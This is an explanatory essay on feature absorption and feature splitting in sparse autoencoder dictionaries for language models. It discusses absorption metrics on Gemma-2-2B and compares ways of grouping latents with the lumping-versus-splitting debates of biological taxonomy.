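Dorrell proves that no latent in an optimal dictionary fires only when another one does. This holds beyond the four-feature example, for a dictionary of any size and whatever other latents it contains. The proof uses a condition on the angles between latents and the inputs on which each is off, but for a nested pair it reduces to a short calculation.

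Suppose that latent 2 fires only when latent 1 does. Lower latent 1's activation by a tiny amount $\varepsilon f_2$ on every input, and add $\varepsilon d_1$ to latent 2's direction to compensate. Latent 1 is always active when latent 2 is, so a small enough reduction never makes its activation negative. The reconstruction doesn't change, because

$$(f_1 - \varepsilon f_2)\,d_1 + f_2\,(d_2 + \varepsilon d_1) = f_1 d_1 + f_2 d_2.$$

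After rescaling latent 2's direction to length one, the penalty on each input changes by approximately

$$-\varepsilon f_2\,(1 - \cos\theta),$$

where $\theta$ is the angle between the two directions. This is negative unless the directions coincide. A dictionary with a nested pair therefore always has a slightly better neighbour, and can't be optimal.

The improvement is available until latent 1, the parent, reaches zero on some input where latent 2, the child, fires. At the optimum, the parent latent must therefore be inactive on some of the child's cases, but not necessarily all of them. In the toy data with varying strengths, for example, the parent latent switched off only when the parent feature's strength fell below about 0.78.

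When strengths don't vary, latents naturally end up as mutually exclusive categories, because there is no activation to transfer between two latents that never fire together. Dorrell shows that such categories are stable if their directions are perpendicular, or if they are at any angle and each is off at least half the time. On this view, absorption is a special case of feature splitting in which one of the categories is "dog, but not labrador", which looks like "dog" unless it is tested on labradors.

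Leaving "labrador" out of the dictionary gives the "dog" latent a different flaw. Dorrell derives a similar condition for features that end up in the reconstruction error. If labradors occur only where dogs do and have no latent of their own, an optimal "dog" latent must include some of the labrador direction, even if the two directions are perpendicular in the model. This is feature hedging again, here derived from optimality. In an optimal dictionary, then, the "dog" latent has gaps if "labrador" has its own latent and is a mixture if it doesn't, so an editor can't get a single clean "dog" latent by changing the width.

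These conditions are necessary for an optimum but not sufficient. They also assume that the penalty is on total activation and that each activation can take its best value, whereas an SAE's encoder has to compute its activations in one simple step. Trained dictionaries may therefore contain nested pairs that the theory rules out, although Dorrell found none among the GPT-2 latents tested on ordinary training text.

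Latents that are not nested on one kind of text can be nested on another. On French Wikipedia, for example, a GPT-2 latent for French loan words fired very widely, including every time a latent for words such as "as" and "like" fired. A list of parent and child latents compiled on one kind of text may therefore be wrong for another.

### "Starts with S" and the word "short"

Chanin and colleagues looked for absorption in a real model using spelling, where the right answer is always known. They gave Gemma-2-2B a few examples such as "tartan has the first letter: T", then a new word whose first letter it had to supply. They trained a linear probe for each letter on the activations at the new word, and looked for matching latents in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's public collection of SAEs.

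One dictionary, for layer 3, has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. Its latent 6510 detects words that start with S with an F1 score of 0.81. F1 combines precision, the share of a detector's firings that are correct, with recall, the share of true cases it detects; a perfect detector scores 1. Latent 6510 does not fire on "short", although the probe detects the S and the model can spell the word. Instead, latent 1085 fires, as it does on "SHORT" and other variants of the word.

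Latent 1085 has a direction whose cosine similarity with the probe is only 0.12, about a fifth of latent 6510's. But it fires on "short" about five times as strongly as latent 6510 fires on S words, so it adds about as much of the "starts with S" direction as latent 6510 normally would.

To see whether the model uses this component, the researchers zeroed one latent at a time and measured how far the model's score for S fell relative to its average score for the other letters. Zeroing latent 1085 lowered this relative score by more than 6, and no other latent had an effect as large as 0.5. This alone doesn't establish absorption, because the model might work out the letter from other information in latent 1085, such as the identity of the word.

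They therefore removed the component along the probe from latent 1085's direction and repeated the ablation. In symbols, if $w$ is the probe direction with length one, they subtracted a multiple of

$$d - (d \cdot w)\,w$$

in place of $d$. The effect on spelling disappeared. The model evidently relied on the small part of latent 1085 that lies along the "starts with S" direction, and could do without everything else in the latent. This is a convincing demonstration, though it concerns one latent in one dictionary.

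### What absorption does to an edit

Suppose that an editor wants the model to lose track of which words start with S, without forgetting what those words mean.

| Latents set to zero | Most S words | "Short" |
|---|---|---|
| 6510 | First letter removed | Unchanged |
| 1085 | Unchanged | First letter and meaning removed |
| Both | First letter removed | First letter and meaning removed |

Ablating latent 6510 alone is incomplete, but also ablating latent 1085 damages a concept that the editor wanted to keep. The damage is large compared with the benefit. Latent 1085 has a cosine similarity of 0.12 with the probe, so only about 1.4% of the squared length of the vector that its ablation subtracts lies along the probe. Nearly all the rest presumably concerns the word "short" itself.

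The control experiment suggests a narrower edit that subtracts only the part of latent 1085's contribution that lies along the probe. This would remove the information about the letter but keep the information about the word. But the editor would need a probe for the concept and need to know that latent 1085 was one of the latents absorbing it.

Chanin and colleagues also tried to change the letter that the model gives. For each word, they zeroed the latent best aligned with the true letter's probe, then set the latent for a randomly chosen letter to its average activation on words that start with that letter. With the best dictionaries, in layers 7 to 9, this had a substantial effect on average, but the model's answer switched completely to the new letter for some words and didn't change at all for others. Absorption would produce such exceptions, although the experiment didn't establish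 the cause for each word. Dictionaries of about 16,000 latents worked better than those of about 65,000.

The same pattern would matter more in a safety edit than it does for first letters. If a general latent for dangerous pathogens had exceptions, they would probably include the best-known pathogens, since those appear often enough in the training text to have their own latents. The edit would then fail on the cases people ask about most. I am extrapolating here from spelling, where most of the evidence on absorption comes from.

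### How often it happens

Chanin and colleagues measure absorption one letter at a time, in four steps:

1. They find the letter's main latents by training probes that can use only $k$ latents. They increase $k$ for as long as each extra latent raises F1 by more than 0.03.
2. They collect the tokens that the full probe classifies correctly but on which every main latent is silent. If there are more than 200, they take a random sample of 200.
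3. On each of these tokens, they estimate the effect of ablating each latent, using a quicker approximation called integrated gradients.
4. They count the token as absorbed if the latent with the largest effect has a cosine similarity above 0.025 with the probe and leads the next latent by at least 1.0.

The absorption rate is then

$$\text{absorption rate} = \frac{\text{absorbed tokens}}{\text{tokens with the letter that the probe classifies correctly}}.$$

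The first step keeps ordinary splitting from being counted as absorption. For instance, one layer-0 dictionary has one latent for words starting with a lowercase "l" and another for words starting with a capital "L". Using both raises F1 considerably, so both count as main latents, and a word that activates only one of them doesn't count as absorption.

The researchers chose the thresholds by inspecting examples, and they judge that any F1 threshold from 0.01 to 0.05, any positive similarity threshold below 0.05 and any lead from 0.5 to 3.0 would work about equally well. The method can't be used beyond layer 17 of Gemma-2-2B, because by then the model has copied the letter to the position where it will answer, and ablating latents at the original word has little effect.

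The average absorption rate varies greatly between dictionaries, reaching about 0.35 in the worst, according to Shi and colleagues. It is higher in wider dictionaries and in those with a lower L0, and it also differs widely between letters. Every dictionary tested showed some absorption, including smaller sets that the researchers trained on Qwen2 0.5B and Llama 3.2 1B. In SAEBench, absorption also worsened as dictionaries grew from 4,000 to 65,000 latents for every type of SAE except Matryoshka, which trains nested dictionaries together.

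The derivation suggests that a parent latent fails to activate on one of its cases only when a more specific latent can absorb that case. Wider dictionaries have more latents for particular words, so more cases can be absorbed. A stronger sparsity penalty increases the reward for keeping the parent latent inactive.

The absorption rate can understate the share of cases that an edit will miss. Suppose the probe recognises 1,000 words that start with S, the main latents don't activate on 150 of them, and 60 of those 150 have one dominant absorbing latent. The absorption rate is 6%, but ablating the main latents leaves 15% of the words unaffected.

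### Does the measure count too little or too much?

Chanin and colleagues think their absorption rate is probably an underestimate, because it counts a token only if the main latents are completely inactive and one other latent dominates. This leaves out partial absorption and cases where several latents share the parent's direction. Partial absorption appeared in the toy data as soon as strengths varied, and one of the paper's authors reports seeing it in the language model as well, in a comment on the forum post about *A is for Absorption*.

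Karvonen and colleagues use a different measure in SAEBench, which covers both situations and works at any layer. It ignores the effect on the model's answer and asks how much each latent contributes along the probe direction $w$:

$$\text{absorption score} = \frac{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} f_i\,(d_i \cdot w)}{\sum_{\text{absorbing}} f_i\,(d_i \cdot w) + \sum_{\text{main}} f_i\,(d_i \cdot w)}.$$

In the toy example where the parent latent fired at 0.22 and the child latent supplied the other 0.78, this formula gives a score of 0.78. The original measure gives zero, because the parent latent is still firing.

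*Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) defines full absorption differently, requiring the main latents to be essentially off and a single other latent to explain at least 40% of the activation's component along the probe. Absorption rates from different papers are therefore not directly comparable.

In *Does the standard SAE feature-absorption metric over-report?*, Dvořák (2026) claims that SAEBench's projection approach overcounts absorption, but does not make this claim about the original rate. Dvořák first reproduced the spelling result on layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, where absorption rose from 0.010 at an L0 of 445 to 0.127 at an L0 of 22. A test on last letters gave a similar curve. Dvořák then applied both the projection approach and the original rate to a property unrelated to spelling, whether a word starts with a capital letter.

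| Measure | Capitalisation | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Projection onto the probe | 0.12 of 130 tokens | 0.03 with a random direction |
| Ablation, Gemma-2-2B | 0 of 727 tokens | – |
| Ablation, Gemma-2-9B | 0 of 273 tokens | 0.045 for spelling at the same layer |

Gemma-2-9B identified capitalised words with 91% accuracy, so the zeros can't be explained by the model being unable to do the task. The ablation measure also still worked at that layer, because it detected absorption in spelling. When Dvořák made the spelling task harder, until the model's accuracy fell to about 90%, he still found absorption rates of roughly 0.02 to 0.035.

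The two measures disagree on capitalisation, but the evidence that the projection measure is the wrong one is weaker. The gap between 0.12 and 0.03 is small, and the two 95% confidence intervals overlap slightly. Only one property outside spelling had enough data for a reliable test, and all the dictionaries came from Gemma Scope. Dvořák also counted tokens on which a single latent dominated by a factor of three, whereas the SAEBench formula adds the shares of several absorbing latents. The result therefore doesn't show how far off a published SAEBench score would be.

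The ablation measure is also a poor standard for judging the projection measure, because it omits shared and partial absorption. Dvořák suggests that the dictionary spreads capitalisation over several latents. If so, no single latent would lead the others by enough to count, and the ablation measure would be zero however many capitalised words the main latents missed. The ablation measure also depends on how well the model performs. On spelling, it rose from 0.011 to 0.030 as accuracy went from 53% to 97%, while the projection measure stayed near 0.60.

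The undercounting and overcounting claims are compatible because they concern different measures. The case for undercounting is stronger, since it follows from how the original rate is defined and the missing cases are known to occur. Neither measure has a well-established error rate. Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, audited six other SAEBench measures but left out absorption, reasoning that it diagnoses one specific failure rather than measuring general quality. A low score on either measure therefore gives an editor little reassurance. In particular, the zero for capitalisation doesn't mean that ablating the main capitalisation latents would remove the concept.

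## How biologists decide where one group ends and another begins

Biologists have argued since at least the 1840s about how finely to divide living things. Lumpers put organisms in one group unless the differences between them are large, while splitters make a new group whenever they find a difference that seems to matter. The naturalist Edward Newman wrote of "hair-splitting" and "lumping" in 1845, and Charles Darwin told the botanist Joseph Hooker in 1857 that it was good to have both lumpers and splitters. In 1945 the palaeontologist George Gaylord Simpson reported what critics said of each side. Critics of splitters said they put two animals in different genera (the rank above species) if they can tell them apart, and in different species if they can't. Critics of lumpers said they call a carnivore a cat if it is neither a dog nor a bear.

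The two camps can disagree widely, as they do about the lemurs of Madagascar. Counts of living lemurs range from about 70 to 112 species and subspecies, depending on the definition of a species, and some specialists would accept only about 50 species. One field guide listed 32 species in 1994, 68 species in 2006, and 112 species and subspecies in 2023. Some of the additions were new discoveries, but many were subspecies that taxonomists had promoted to species or known populations that they had divided.

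*Incongruence between genetic and morphological diversity in Microcebus griseorufus of Beza Mahafaly* (Heckman, Rasoazanabary and colleagues, 2006) defended the growing list of species of mouse lemurs, the smallest lemurs, attributing it more to earlier ignorance than to a new taste for splitting. Mouse lemurs are active at night and probably don't recognise mates by coat colour, so separate species could look almost alike. The anthropologist Ian Tattersall, who recognised 42 lemur species in 1982, objects that taxonomists now mistake regional variety for separate species. Both sides look at much the same animals, so they need a rule for deciding when populations count as separate species.

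### Grouping by overall similarity

The phenetic method groups organisms by how much they resemble each other overall. The idea goes back to the naturalist Michel Adanson, who argued in 1763 for using every observable trait, as Fraix-Burnet (2016), in *Concepts of Classification and Taxonomy Phylogenetic Classification*, recounts. The biologists Robert Sokal and Peter Sneath made it into a numerical procedure in 1963:

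1. Score each organism on many characters, such as whether it has feathers.
2. Give every character the same weight, so that nobody's opinion about which ones matter can affect the result.
3. Compute the similarity of each pair. The simplest measure is the share of characters on which the two agree.
4. Join the most similar pair, treat it as a single unit, recompute the similarities, and repeat until everything is in one tree.
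5. Cut the tree at a chosen level of similarity. Whatever is still joined at that level forms a group.

Here is a small example, with 1 for present and 0 for absent:

| Character | Lizard | Crocodile | Pigeon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shelled egg | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Four-chambered heart | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Gizzard | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Feathers | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Wings | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Toothless beak | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Warm blood | 0 | 0 | 1 |

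The lizard and the crocodile match on five of seven characters, a similarity of 0.71. The crocodile and the pigeon match on three (0.43), and the lizard and the pigeon on one (0.14). The lizard and the crocodile therefore join first. The pigeon joins them at 0.29, its average similarity to the pair. A cut at 0.5 gives two groups, which correspond to the traditional reptiles and birds. A cut at 0.8 gives three groups, and a cut at 0.2 gives one.

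### Grouping by descent

In 1950, the German entomologist Willi Hennig proposed grouping organisms instead by how recently they shared an ancestor. His method, called cladistics, separates ancestral character states, which the organisms' distant ancestors already had, from derived ones, which arose later. Only shared derived states count as evidence of a closer relationship, because organisms that share one probably inherited it from an ancestor that others don't have.

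To find out which states are ancestral, biologists look at a more distant relative. A salamander has none of the seven traits in the table, so they would treat 0 as the ancestral state for every trait. Four of the five agreements between the lizard and the crocodile then don't count as evidence of a close relationship, because both animals lack feathers, wings, a beak and warm blood, as the salamander does. The fifth, the shelled egg, is derived, but the pigeon has it too. The crocodile and the pigeon share two derived traits that the lizard lacks, so the cladistic method groups the crocodile with the pigeon.

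With more characters, the evidence usually conflicts. The standard way of weighing it, called maximum parsimony, is to choose the tree that requires the fewest evolutionary changes:

| Closest relatives | Changes in heart and gizzard | Other changes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crocodile and pigeon | 2 | 5 | 7 |
| Lizard and crocodile | 4 | 5 | 9 |
| Lizard and pigeon | 4 | 5 | 9 |

If lizards and crocodiles were each other's closest relatives, the four-chambered heart and the gizzard would each have had to evolve twice, or evolve once and then disappear in lizards.

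A similarity tree and a tree of descent can look the same. Fraix-Burnet, an astrophysicist who applies cladistics to galaxies, illustrates the difference with three places in the Alps. A similarity tree shows that Les Houches and Chamonix are close together and that Geneva is far from both, but it doesn't show whether the route from Les Houches to Geneva goes through Chamonix.

### Reptiles, birds and leftovers

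Hennig's method also allows names only for monophyletic groups, each consisting of an ancestor and all its descendants. Crocodiles and birds form one such group, together with extinct relatives like the dinosaurs.

Reptiles, as traditionally defined, are a paraphyletic group, meaning one that includes a common ancestor but only some of its descendants. Lizards, snakes, turtles and crocodiles all descend from one ancestor, but so do birds, which the traditional group leaves out. A cladist has to count birds as reptiles or stop using the name for a formal group.

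Birds and mammals became warm-blooded independently, so "warm-blooded animals" would be a polyphyletic group. The members of such a group come from separate branches, and the group doesn't include their common ancestor.

A paraphyletic group can still be useful. A zookeeper deciding which enclosures need heat lamps has to know which animals can't warm themselves. Shared descent is a poor guide to that, so "reptiles without birds" is a more useful group for the keeper than "crocodiles and birds".

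Wastebasket taxa, which are named groups for organisms that fit nowhere else, are harder to defend. Taxonomists often define them by what their members lack. The old kingdom Protista contained every organism with a cell nucleus that wasn't an animal, a plant or a fungus. The order Insectivora began with moles, shrews and hedgehogs, which do belong together. Taxonomists then added tree shrews, which are closer to primates, and tenrecs, which belong to another branch of the mammals. Biologists could therefore infer little else about an animal from its membership in Insectivora. Such groups can last a long time. Taxonomists didn't divide one large family of wasps, the Pteromalidae, into 24 families until 2022.

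### What each method leaves to judgement

The result of the phenetic method depends on the choice of characters. A biologist could reasonably score feathers, wings, a beak and warm blood as a single character, because they all belong to one way of life. The table then has four rows. The crocodile matches the pigeon on three of them and the lizard on two, so the method now groups the crocodile with the pigeon. The cladistic result stays the same, because a trait found only in the pigeon adds one change to every possible tree.

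Pheneticists can reply that seven characters are far too few. With hundreds, no single decision matters much, and anyone can repeat the calculation without guessing at evolutionary history. This answers the charge of subjectivity fairly well, but more characters won't help if most of them reflect the same adaptation. Shared adaptations can also mislead parsimony. Mammals and birds both have warm blood and four-chambered hearts, so a cladist who added a mouse to the table would need other characters to outweigh that link.

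Biologists must also choose how much genetic difference separates one group from another. In *Comparison of the Efficiency of Single-Locus Species Delimitation Methods* (2023), Karabanov, Kotov and colleagues applied fifteen methods to sequences of a single gene from fish in a Russian lake, along with related sequences from public databases. The methods found between 16 and 43 species-like units, and their results agreed well only on the genera. One method with a fixed threshold of 2.1% genetic difference gave 26 units, while another that set its threshold at 3.2%, based on a gap in the data, gave about 16. Karabanov and colleagues trusted the methods whose results agreed most with one another. This is sensible, although methods that all rely on one gene can also share the errors it introduces.

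Biologists can set the boundary between species by calibrating it against well-studied cases. Van Elst, Sgarlata and colleagues (2024) did this for mouse lemurs in *Integrative taxonomy clarifies the evolution of a cryptic primate clade*. Within a species, animals that live farther apart usually differ more genetically. The researchers measured this effect in two well-studied mouse lemur species, then tested whether pairs of supposed species differed by more than distance would explain. If the result was unclear, the pair had to pass three further genetic tests and also differ substantially in body measurements, climate, breeding season or calls. The researchers merged pairs that failed, which reduced the number of species from 26 to 19.

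Biologists merged one pair of groups that scored 0.45 on an index of genetic divergence, but kept apart another pair that scored only 0.38. No single cutoff on that index could have produced both decisions. The merged pair bred at the same time of year, and their climates overlapped about as much as those of populations within a single species. The other pair bred at different times and had no overlap in climate. The method still relies on judgement, because biologists have to choose the benchmark species and decide which other traits count, but they state those decisions openly.

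In cladistics, a tree of descent shows the branches but not which ones deserve a name or at what rank. One recent classification of ferns recognises 319 genera, and another recognises about 212. Supporters of the larger number say that it reflects better data, and that their genera already average about 33 species, more than those of flowering plants. Opponents reply that so many genera make names unstable and plants hard to identify, and that comparing the sizes of genera is meaningless. These arguments are mostly about what makes a classification convenient, and a more accurate tree wouldn't settle them.

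The finest branches that biologists identify as species may be only populations. Jeet Sukumaran and Lacey Knowles tested this in 2017 by simulating evolution in which populations separate first and only some later become species. When they ran a popular program for delimiting species on the simulated DNA, it sometimes picked out populations instead. According to The Molecular Ecologist's *False detection of "true" species under the multi-species coalescent model* (2017), Sukumaran and Knowles advise biologists to check such results against anatomy, ecology and behaviour.

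*Phylogenetics in space* (2022) reports critics' reply that the simulation made speciation instantaneous, so no method could have told the two kinds of split apart. This objection weakens the test as evidence about one program, but it doesn't make genetic data sufficient. *Incorporating the speciation process into species delimitation* (2021) offers an improved method and still calls inferences of this type from genetic data alone unreliable. The difficulty also arises with real animals. In *A comparative approach for species delimitation based on multiple methods* (2020), two programs strongly supported three giraffe species and another supported five, but only two of the five had distinctive mutations of their own.

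Hybridization causes a different problem because it can rejoin branches that a tree shows as permanently separate. When two species interbreed, an animal can inherit most of its features from one and some of its genes from the other. *Invasive Cyprinid Fish in Europe Originate from the Single Introduction* (2011) describes a fish in Poland that researchers had identified as a stone moroko, an Asian species. Part of its DNA closely matched that of the gudgeon, a European relative, so a tree built from that part alone would group the fish with the gudgeons. Biologists can compare many genes and treat one that conflicts with the rest as a sign of interbreeding, which works well if crosses are rare. If crosses are common, there may be no single correct tree.

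Lineages can also be partway through separating. *Genetic Diversity and Conservation Units* (2018) describes speciation as a continuum from isolated populations to unambiguous species, and treats each named species as a hypothesis. Some disputes over boundaries may therefore have no correct answer.

### Taxonomic inflation

Critics use the term "taxonomic inflation" for growth in the number of species that results from taxonomists redrawing boundaries. *Taxonomic inflation* (Isaac, Mallet and Mace, 2004) attributed most of the rapid growth in species numbers to changes in the species concept that turned known subspecies into species. *New Taxonomy and the Origin of Species* (Meiri and Mace, 2007) gives the clouded leopard of Borneo and Sumatra as an example. The Times of London put this "new" big cat on its front page in 2007, although the zoologist Georges Cuvier had described it in 1823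 and later taxonomists had made it a subspecies. The number of recognised mammal species rose from 4,659 in 1993 to 5,418 in 2005.

Much of the growth in species counts comes from the phylogenetic species concept, which in its usual form counts any population with its own line of descent and a consistent distinguishing trait as a species. *The impact of species concept on biodiversity studies* (Agapow et al., 2004) compares classifications of the same organisms under this concept and others. Surveys using the phylogenetic concept found 48% more species, with smaller populations and ranges. This is partly because splitting a species divides its animals among the new ones. If a taxonomist divides a species of 9,000 animals into three equal parts, each new species has 3,000 animals and looks more endangered, even though the total number of animals is the same.

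An increase in the number of recognized species doesn't necessarily mean that taxonomy has become worse. New evidence supported raising a clouded leopard subspecies to a full species, and *Cryptic species conservation* (2024) reports that a great many named species have turned out to contain several species that don't interbreed. *Species delimitation based on diagnosis and monophyly* (2018) attributes the naming of too many species mainly to careless use of the phylogenetic species concept, such as naming species based on one gene or samples from too few places.

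*Inferring Time-to-Speciation From Hybrid Zone Analysis Informs Assessments of Taxonomic Inflation* (2026) proposes counting a split as inflation if the supposed species would mix freely wherever they met. The study used places where lineages do meet to estimate how long they must be apart before they become separate species. Over the history of taxonomy, a growing number of newly described amphibian species have fallen short of that benchmark. Some of the new species are therefore real discoveries, but others probably wouldn't stay separate.

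### When a boundary changes what people do

A real division can still be useless for a particular task. The stone moroko has spread from East Asia through much of Europe. Karabanov, Kodukhova and colleagues (2021), in *Journey to the West*, identified four lineages in its native range and found that three of them had contributed to the invasion. These lineages now live side by side, but naming them as separate species or subspecies has offered no practical advantage for studying or controlling the invasion. A manager would treat them all the same way, though that would change if, say, one of them tolerated cold water that kept the others out.

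Where biologists draw the line between species can decide whether a population gets conservation help. Threatened populations compete for money and legal protection, which are easier to win for a rare species than for an unusual population of a common one. Supporters of splitting Madagascar's lemurs into more species make this argument openly, because most lemur populations are in a critical state and an unnamed population may disappear unnoticed.

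Coyne and Mayer (2024), in *Carl Zimmer on species and conservation*, reply that people can conserve biological diversity whatever species concept they use. The law often allows this. Garnett and Christidis, in *Implications of changing species definitions for conservation purposes*, found that most laws and treaties on threatened species don't define a species at all. Russia, for instance, protects the vendace, a small relative of the salmon, only in the one lake that Karabanov and colleagues sampled. They consider it unscientific to call that population a species in order to protect it, and in this case doing so clearly wasn't necessary. But where funding depends on the species list, there is still an incentive to split species.

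Splitting can also prevent genetic rescue, in which managers bring in animals from elsewhere to breed with a small, isolated population. Such populations become inbred, which lowers their fertility and survival, and the new animals can often help. Frankham, Ballou and colleagues (2012) point out in *Implications of different species concepts for conserving biodiversity* that small populations change quickly by chance alone, so they soon acquire the consistent differences that qualify them as species under the phylogenetic concept. The populations most in need of rescue are therefore among the most likely to count as separate species, and rescuing them would mean crossing species, which the law may forbid.

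Clavero, Naves and colleagues (2024), in *Taxonomic inflation as a conservation trap for inbred populations*, believe that a doubtful subspecies label is hindering the conservation of the capercaillie, a large grouse, in the Cantabrian Mountains of Spain. An ornithologist classified the population as a subspecies in the 1960s because of its smaller beak and darker colour, but recent DNA evidence doesn't support the division. The population fell by about 90% between 1978 and 2019, and the average clutch has shrunk by almost half in 70 years. In a captive breeding programme, 204 eggs produced only 23 surviving chicks. Conservationists stressed for decades how distinct these birds were, and there is now resistance to mixing them with other capercaillies.

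Florida panther managers faced the same objection but brought in eight female pumas from Texas in 1995. *Inbreeding Depression in Wild Mammals* (2026) reports that the population then tripled and its genetic diversity doubled. It also cites an analysis in which new genes benefited small, inbred populations in 92.9% of 156 cases. These figures may slightly overstate the method's benefits, since managers presumably chose promising cases, and newcomers add to a population's numbers even if their genes don't help.

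Crossing two populations can also produce offspring less fit than either parent, if the populations have adapted to different conditions or their genes no longer work well together. Biologists call this outbreeding depression. *Hybridization and extinction* (2016) left open whether fear of it had made managers too cautious. *Seven reasons why threatened species managers must consider genetic health* (2026) concludes that the danger is real but that people often invoke it where it doesn't apply. The capercaillie population is already close to extinction, so doing nothing looks riskier than crossing, although nobody can be sure that a rescue would work after such a long decline.

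Frankham and colleagues would draw the boundary between species where mixing does harm. For populations that live apart, they require evidence that few genes pass between them, and either evidence that crosses would be less fit or good reason to predict this from differences in adaptation or chromosomes. This suits a manager who has to decide whether to mix two populations. But the evidence is hard to get for rare animals, and the definition would leave some distinct populations without a species name, so laws would have to cover populations as well as species to protect them.

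## Deciding which latents count as one concept

An editor who has found one latent for a concept must decide which others to ablate with it. Researchers have grouped latents by similarity, by nesting and by common effect. Latents are similar if their directions lie close together or if they tend to fire together. A specific latent is nested under a general one if it fires only when the general one does. Latents have a common effect if ablating them changes the same behaviour.

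Grouping by similarity closely resembles the phenetic method in biology. Grouping by nesting is closer to the cladistic method, because both put a general member together with everything under it. Grouping by common effect matches neither, but it is how the zookeeper grouped the animals that need heat lamps. The researchers behind these methods didn't present them as counterparts of biological ones. The comparison is only an analogy, and it fails in some places that matter for editing.

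### Grouping latents by similarity

The simplest measure of similarity is the cosine between two decoder directions, which an editor can compute without running the model on any text. O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) used it in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* to compare dictionaries of different sizes. They trained the dictionaries on embeddings of about 420,000 abstracts in astronomy and computer science, where each embedding is a single vector that summarises a whole text. For each latent in a larger dictionary, they found the most similar one in a smaller dictionary. Some latents reappeared almost unchanged, and others covered part of their neighbour's subject. Every latent has a nearest neighbour, even if nothing in the smaller dictionary is closely related to it, and a few had little in common with theirs, much like the novel latents that Leask and colleagues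 found by stitching.

Cosine similarity also can't determine which shared property to group by. In the nine-latent dictionary of coloured shapes, the direction for "blue square" has a cosine of 0.5 with both "blue circle" and "red square", so the directions give no reason to group by colour rather than shape. An editor has to choose based on the purpose of the grouping, as pheneticists must when they choose which characters to score.

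Absorbing latents are even harder to find this way. The "short" latent has a cosine of only 0.12 with the "starts with S" probe, and Chanin and colleagues put most absorbing latents between 0.05 and 0.15. Activations in Gemma-2-2B have 2,304 dimensions, where two random directions typically have an absolute cosine of about 0.02. If a dictionary's 16,000 latents pointed in random directions, more than a hundred would have a cosine above 0.05 with the probe by chance. A cutoff low enough to catch the absorbing latents would therefore include many unrelated ones.

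Co-activation, the other measure of similarity, compares when latents fire. Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Concepts*, ran 50,000 documents through Gemma-2-2B and recorded which of about 16,000 latents fired within the same block of 256 tokens. They tried five ways of turning these counts into a similarity score. One was the phi coefficient, the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables:

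$$\varphi = \frac{n_{11}n_{00} - n_{10}n_{01}}{\sqrt{(n_{11}+n_{10})(n_{01}+n_{00})(n_{11}+n_{01})(n_{10}+n_{00})}}.$$

Here $n_{11}$ counts the blocks in which both latents fire, $n_{00}$ counts those in which neither does, and the other two count those in which only one does. When Li and colleagues asked for two clusters, they got one for code and mathematics and one for English text. Adding a third cluster mostly split the English latents into those for dialogue and short messages and those for long scientific papers.

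Latents that fire together also tend to point in similar directions. Li and colleagues clustered the latents again by decoder cosine, and the phi clusters matched these new clusters best. The match was 954 standard deviations above what shuffled labels would give. In a separate test, a classifier predicted a latent's phi cluster from its direction, and beat the same classifier on random directions by 74 standard deviations. These figures rule out chance, but the match could still be weak, since with thousands of latents even a weak match can be many standard deviations from chance. The clusters are also much too broad for editing, because ablating the code-and-mathematics cluster would switch off roughly half the dictionary.

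An editor who wants narrower groups has to choose how close together two latents must fire to be grouped. Split latents seldom fire on the same token, because no token is both "Monday" and "Tuesday", and a fully absorbed parent never fires on the same token as the child that absorbed it. Counting only latents that fire on the same token therefore misses the related latents an editor most needs to find. Counting latents that fire within the same block of 256 tokens can catch them, but it also links "Monday" to anything else that tends to appear in the same documents.

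*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) describes a confusion between two sources of co-activation. Some latents fire together because they jointly represent one structure, and others because their concepts often occur together in the data. Latents that fire on nearly everything also dominate the raw co-activation counts. The phi coefficient corrects for how often each latent fires, which addresses this dominance but doesn't separate the two sources of co-activation.

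Co-activation is most useful when the dictionary has split one structure across several latents. Clarke, Bhatnagar and Bloom found clusters of latents in GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2-2B that together map out an interpretable subspace, especially in small dictionaries. If several latents each cover part of the circle for the days of the week, the cluster is a more sensible target for editing than any single latent.

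### Grouping latents by nesting

Let $T_i$ be the set of inputs on which latent $i$ fires. A child latent $c$ is nested under a parent latent $p$ to the extent that the parent fires whenever the child does:

$$P(p \mid c) = \frac{|T_p \cap T_c|}{|T_c|}.$$

A value of 1 means that every input that activates the child also activates the parent. Unlike cosine or phi, this measure has a direction. For example, "tennis racket" implies "tennis", but not the reverse.

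O'Neill and colleagues used co-activation to build hierarchies, which they call feature families, within a single dictionary:

1. They count how often each pair of latents fires on the same abstract, divide by how often one of them fires, and discard values below 0.1.
2. They keep the strongest links that connect the latents without forming a loop.
3. They point each link from the latent that fires more often to the one that fires less often.
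4. They take each latent at the top, together with everything below it, as a family. Then they remove the parents and repeat, to find smaller families that may overlap with the earlier ones.

A typical family had five to seven latents. In astronomy, parents fired with their children 7 to 12 times as often as the children fired with one another, as expected if the children were separate kinds of the parent concept. In computer science, the ratio was only 1.2 to 3.5. Between 23% and 41% of latents belonged to a family whose description reliably predicted when the family fired, so most had no usable family.

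O'Neill and colleagues also edited search queries by changing the weights of a whole family at once. A language model then compared the search results before and after, and tried to pick the edited topic from five options. Family edits did about as well as edits to single latents. They beat rewriting the query in words only when they reduced a topic's weight. This is mildly encouraging for ablation, which only reduces weights. But picking a topic from five options is an easy test, and it doesn't show whether any of the topic remained.

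Absorption can make a child latent look unrelated to its parent in the firing data, even when its meaning clearly falls under the parent's. In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Learn Meaningful Concept Hierarchies?*, Grandien, Steinmann and colleagues (2026) require a parent to be active whenever its child is, and the parent's activation to rise with the child's. They tested several types of SAE on images and found that absorption systematically damaged the hierarchies, whether the parent switched off or only fired more weakly.

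*A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) gives a more general account that treats both concepts and latents as sets of inputs. When a latent splits, its set is roughly the union of several specific sets that barely overlap. An absorbed latent's set leaves out part of a child concept.

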